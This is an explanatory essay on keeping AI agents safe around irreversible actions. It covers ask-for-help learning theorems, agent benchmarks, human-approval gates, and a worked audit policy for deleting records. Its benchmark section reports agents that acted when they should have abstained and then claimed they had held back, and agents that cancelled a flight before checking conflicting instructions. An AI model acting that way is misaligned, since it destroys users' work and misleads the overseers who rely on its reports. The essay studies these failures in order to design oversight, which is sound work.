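An agent with a 90% chance of getting through each of ten rounds has an average of 90%, but its chance of getting through all ten is only 35%. If its chance in any one round is zero, its chance of getting through all ten is also zero, however well it does afterwards. Requiring the agent to get through every round is much stricter than controlling a long-run average, as adaptive conformal methods do.

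The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to both approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The agent never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It can still apply the mentor's answer for one input to similar inputs. Using the mentor's action for input x′ on input x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × (distance between x and x′), for some constant L.

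Even with this help, Plaut and colleagues prove that worst-case regret approaches 1 for any agent that asks about a share of inputs that shrinks to zero. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The agent can't use the safe action in one section to work out the safe action in the next, so an agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections.

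For example, with a million rounds, 10,000 sections and an L of 1, the wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections. If half its guesses are wrong, it makes about 450,000 mistakes, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. The mentor would certainly have avoided it. So in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking in a substantial share of rounds forever or almost surely cause a catastrophe.

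The dilemma disappears if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of actions. Policies that act above some fixed score have a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy acts on the lower of two scores but not the higher. In the worst-case construction, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

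A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs come from distributions that aren't too concentrated on a few points. If an adversary can pick the exact inputs, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. This condition is stricter, and even policies with a single cut-off fail it.

The algorithm mostly follows policies that have matched the mentor's past answers, and it asks the mentor at occasional random times to keep that comparison up to date. It also asks before taking an action if the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose that action. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each mistake.

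This model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so it ignores that a bad action can lead to worse situations later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes that limitation. In its model, actions determine later situations, the agent cannot return from some of them, and nobody resets it. The agent has to earn rewards as well as stay safe. Its regret is the difference between its total reward and the mentor's, with each facing the consequences of their own actions.

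The proof first converts a learner that sees every correct answer into one that sees only the answers to the occasional questions it asks. Having the learner also ask about unfamiliar situations produces an agent that avoids catastrophe. The last step shows that any agent with such a guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, because it seldom enters situations that the mentor would have avoided. Under the same learnability conditions, the average reward lost per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero.

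The share of steps on which the agent asks a mentor for help may fall very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For ten numbers and a million steps, this is about 530,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They also acknowledge that it must measure without error how similar situations are, and that a mentor may not always be available.

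These theorems assume a mentor who never tires and answers every question before the agent has to act. Their guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it means little if the mentor is as unreliable as the testers who blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

The mentor's policy is fixed too, which is a problem when base rates shift. If obsolete records become rare, the right decision about an identical-looking record can change from deleting it to keeping it. In a pure prevalence shift, every record still looks familiar, so the agent has no special reason to ask the mentor. The theorems could cover this case only if the input included something that reveals the base rate, such as the latest audit results.

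### Whether current agents ask when they should

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with four possible responses: act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. Most scenarios come in pairs that differ in one respect. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent proposes moving a thumbnail to the bin, where it can be recovered for 30 days, in one scenario and deleting it permanently in the other.

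All the models acted less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points. This suggests they take reversibility into account, though 13 of the 24 pairs that varied reversibility or stakes also changed something else.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of its tasks. The experiment can't explain the drop because the two settings differed in several ways: the tasks neither showed the proposed action nor mentioned permission. But an operator shouldn't approve an agent just because it gives cautious answers to questions about hypothetical actions.

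When the scenarios included written rules, the three models tested followed them with 97.3% to 100% balanced accuracy. These rules were about permission, and models apply probability thresholds much less reliably.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired tasks that an agent should complete with nearly identical ones that it should decline or query. The best of 17 models got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were no better at holding back when a task would change something than when it only required a report. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have abstained, they acted and then claimed to have held back. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

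An operator can put the check outside the agent instead of relying on the agent's own caution. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name, in which developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so it requires the user's approval. Scrolling is never irreversible, so it runs at once. Clicking a button might be, so a separate language model judges whether the user needs to approve it.

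This design reserves the user's attention for a limited set of actions, and the agent can't override the "always" label by arguing against it. The middle category still depends on a fallible judge, since the same click can open a menu or submit a payment. Like the scores in Sahoo's budget for irreversible effects, the labels don't reflect how likely an action is to be wrong.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a check that blocks an agent's next step if required information is missing, if the agent can't confirm the current state, or if nobody has authorised a high-impact change. It also determines whether the agent then asks a specific question, makes one limited check or hands the case over. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, enforcing the check in software blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and usability on authorised tasks was 75% to 92%.

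### A policy for deleting records

Suppose an agent examines 1,000 records a day and permanently deletes those it judges obsolete. Keeping an obsolete record costs 1 and deleting a needed one costs 19, so it should delete only records that are at least 95% likely to be obsolete. The scores are normally distributed as before, with a mean of 0 for needed records and 3 for obsolete ones. At present 40% of the records are obsolete. The operator could adopt the following policy:

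1. The validated range is 20% to 60% obsolete. Outside it, the agent makes no permanent deletions.
2. The cut-off is the right one for 20%, the least favourable base rate still plausible. This requires a likelihood ratio of 19 × 4 = 76, or a score of 2.94.
3. An audit takes place after 200 deletions or 1,000 records, whichever comes first. The auditor checks 100 records chosen at random before the agent acted on them, and saved copies of a random quarter of the deleted records. Deletions stop if fewer than 12 of the 100 are obsolete, because the 95% confidence interval then lies entirely below 20%. They also stop if the copies show too many mistakes.
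4. If nobody carries out the audit, the agent marks obsolete records but doesn't delete them.

If the operator could be sure that the share was 40%, a likelihood ratio of 28.5 would be enough to justify deletion. At that share, the cautious cut-off gives up about 9% of the benefit, if each correct deletion counts as a gain of 1 and each wrongful one as a loss of 19.

Suppose another team removes nearly all the obsolete records just after an audit. The obsolete share falls overnight from 40% to 2%, and the remaining records look the same as before. The required likelihood ratio rises to 931. The table shows the results over the next 30 days.

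| Policy | Obsolete records deleted | Needed records deleted | Net benefit (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for 40%, no audits | 390 | 131 | −2,090 |
| Cut-off for 20%, no audits | 313 | 48 | −590 |
| Cut-off for 20%, audit after 200 deletions only | 174 | 26 | −330 |
| Full policy | 10 | 1.6 | −20 |
| Cut-off for 2% from the first day | 131 | 2.3 | +90 |

A cap on deletions alone works badly here because the agent now deletes only 12 records a day, down from about 210, and so takes almost 17 days to reach the next audit. The limit of 1,000 records brings the audit forward to the first day. The auditor's random sample of 100 records would then contain about two obsolete ones, and deletions would stop.

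The cap on deletions limits the damage from a different failure. If a faulty data feed gave every record a high score when only 40% were obsolete, the agent would stop after 200 deletions, having destroyed 120 needed records. Without the cap, it would destroy 600 before the audit. The random sample would look normal, but most of the saved copies would be of needed records.

Stopping after the fall gives up very little, because even a perfectly corrected cut-off would produce a benefit of about 3 a day, compared with 190 before.

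Keeping records when no auditor answers is the right default only because somebody can delete them later. If the benefit of a missed day were lost for good, it would be better to keep deleting without an audit for a day unless a fall to 2% was more than about 90% likely. But the marked records are still there the next day, so a delay normally does little more than use extra storage.

### Letting the agent change its own threshold

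Under this policy, a person has to approve any new cut-off. An agent that could recalibrate itself would respond sooner to a true prevalence shift, where keeping the old cut-off also causes mistakes. If an audit found 40 obsolete records in 100, an agent allowed to move to the cut-off for 40% prevalence would gain about 19 per 1,000 records.

A wrong or manipulated base-rate estimate can loosen the safeguard. Suppose a database has 1,000 records, of which 2% are obsolete, and someone who wants evidence deleted adds 1,450 worthless records. The share of obsolete records is now 60%, just inside the validated range. That estimate is correct, but the original records are no more likely to be obsolete than before. An agent that recalibrated to 60% would lower the required likelihood ratio from 76 to about 13, and would delete about nine of the needed records instead of one or two. Estimating the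 base rate separately for each source of records would prevent this particular manipulation.

One compromise is to let the agent tighten the threshold on its own but require approval to loosen it. Tightening has to mean allowing fewer irreversible actions, so a monitor that lets unflagged commands run would tighten its threshold by flagging more commands.

The case for the rule is that deletion is irreversible, even though wrongly tightening the cut-off can lose more than wrongly loosening it. If the agent tightens to the cut-off for 2% while 40% of records are obsolete, it forgoes a benefit of about 104 per 1,000 records. If it loosens to the cut-off for 40% while only 2% are obsolete, the extra net harm is about 50. But the agent can still delete the remaining obsolete records next week, while it can't recover needed records it has deleted.

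The rule also makes the agent too strict over time, because estimates vary by chance and the agent tightens after every low one but never loosens again. With a steady 40% share and audits of 100 records, the lowest estimate in 30 audits would typically be about 30%, and a threshold based on it would lose about 2% of the benefit. With audits of only 20 records, the lowest estimate would be about 20% and the loss about 9%. The operator can limit this by reviewing the threshold on a fixed schedule, which also gives the reviewer a few well-documented requests to consider instead of a constant stream.

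Waiting for approval does much more harm where inaction is irreversible. Suppose the agent could delete obsolete records only on the day it found them. Loosening from the 20% cut-off to the 40% one would gain 19 per 1,000 records if the share really was 40%, and lose 50 if it was 2%. If those were the only two possibilities, the agent should loosen without waiting for approval unless the chance of the lower share was above about 27%. For a missile battery that has 90 seconds to react, a rule that requires five minutes for approval effectively bans loosening.

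Waymo made its cars less cautious after the power cut. Smart Cities Dive quotes the company as saying that a fleetwide update would let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". People made that decision with hindsight, too late to help the cars already waiting.

People can approve a looser threshold in advance for emergencies they can foresee. The looser threshold should take effect only on evidence the agent can't produce or alter, such as an outage notice from the electricity company or a track from a second radar, and it should expire after a set time. The operator still has to decide in advance which mistake the system should risk in unforeseen emergencies.

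### Turning an irreversible step into a reversible one

Changing the action is often easier than perfecting the threshold. *Revisable by Design* argues that only different tools, or a plan that leaves irreversible steps until later, can make a completed action easier to undo. A better model or planner can't.

An agent can prepare a batch of changes that takes effect only when a separate step commits it. It can delay each action for a fixed time so that somebody can cancel it, or move records to a bin instead of destroying them. The order of steps also matters, so an agent rebooking a flight should secure the new one before cancelling the old one.

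Suppose deleted records stay in a bin for 30 days, restoring one costs 0.5, and people notice 90% of wrongful deletions in that time. The average cost of a wrongful deletion then falls from 19 to

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.35

and the probability threshold falls from 95% to 70%. But if people consult each record only once a year, they will notice only about 8% of the mistakes within 30 days, and the threshold falls only to 94.6%.

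The window also has to be longer than the time it takes to detect a shift. In the slow example from the section on monitoring, detection took 68,000 cases, or 68 days at 1,000 cases a day. A 30-day bin would have permanently discarded more than half of the early mistakes by then. The agent must not be able to empty the bin itself, because a compromised or mistaken agent could then make its deletions permanent.

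*Parallax* (2026), a design for agent security, requires software to save the current state before any destructive action. It acknowledges that this may not help with sent emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services, and recommends human approval for such irreversible actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, and even fewer could undo an external effect such as a payment.

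Some actions can't have a recovery period. People who read a leaked secret can't unlearn it, and a missile may miss its target if its launch is delayed for a second opinion. Recoverable deletion can also defeat the purpose of deleting. If the law requires a company to erase someone's medical records by a certain date, it can't keep a copy in the bin after that date. The agent can stage the deletion in the weeks before the deadline to give people time to object, but it must permanently delete the records by the deadline.
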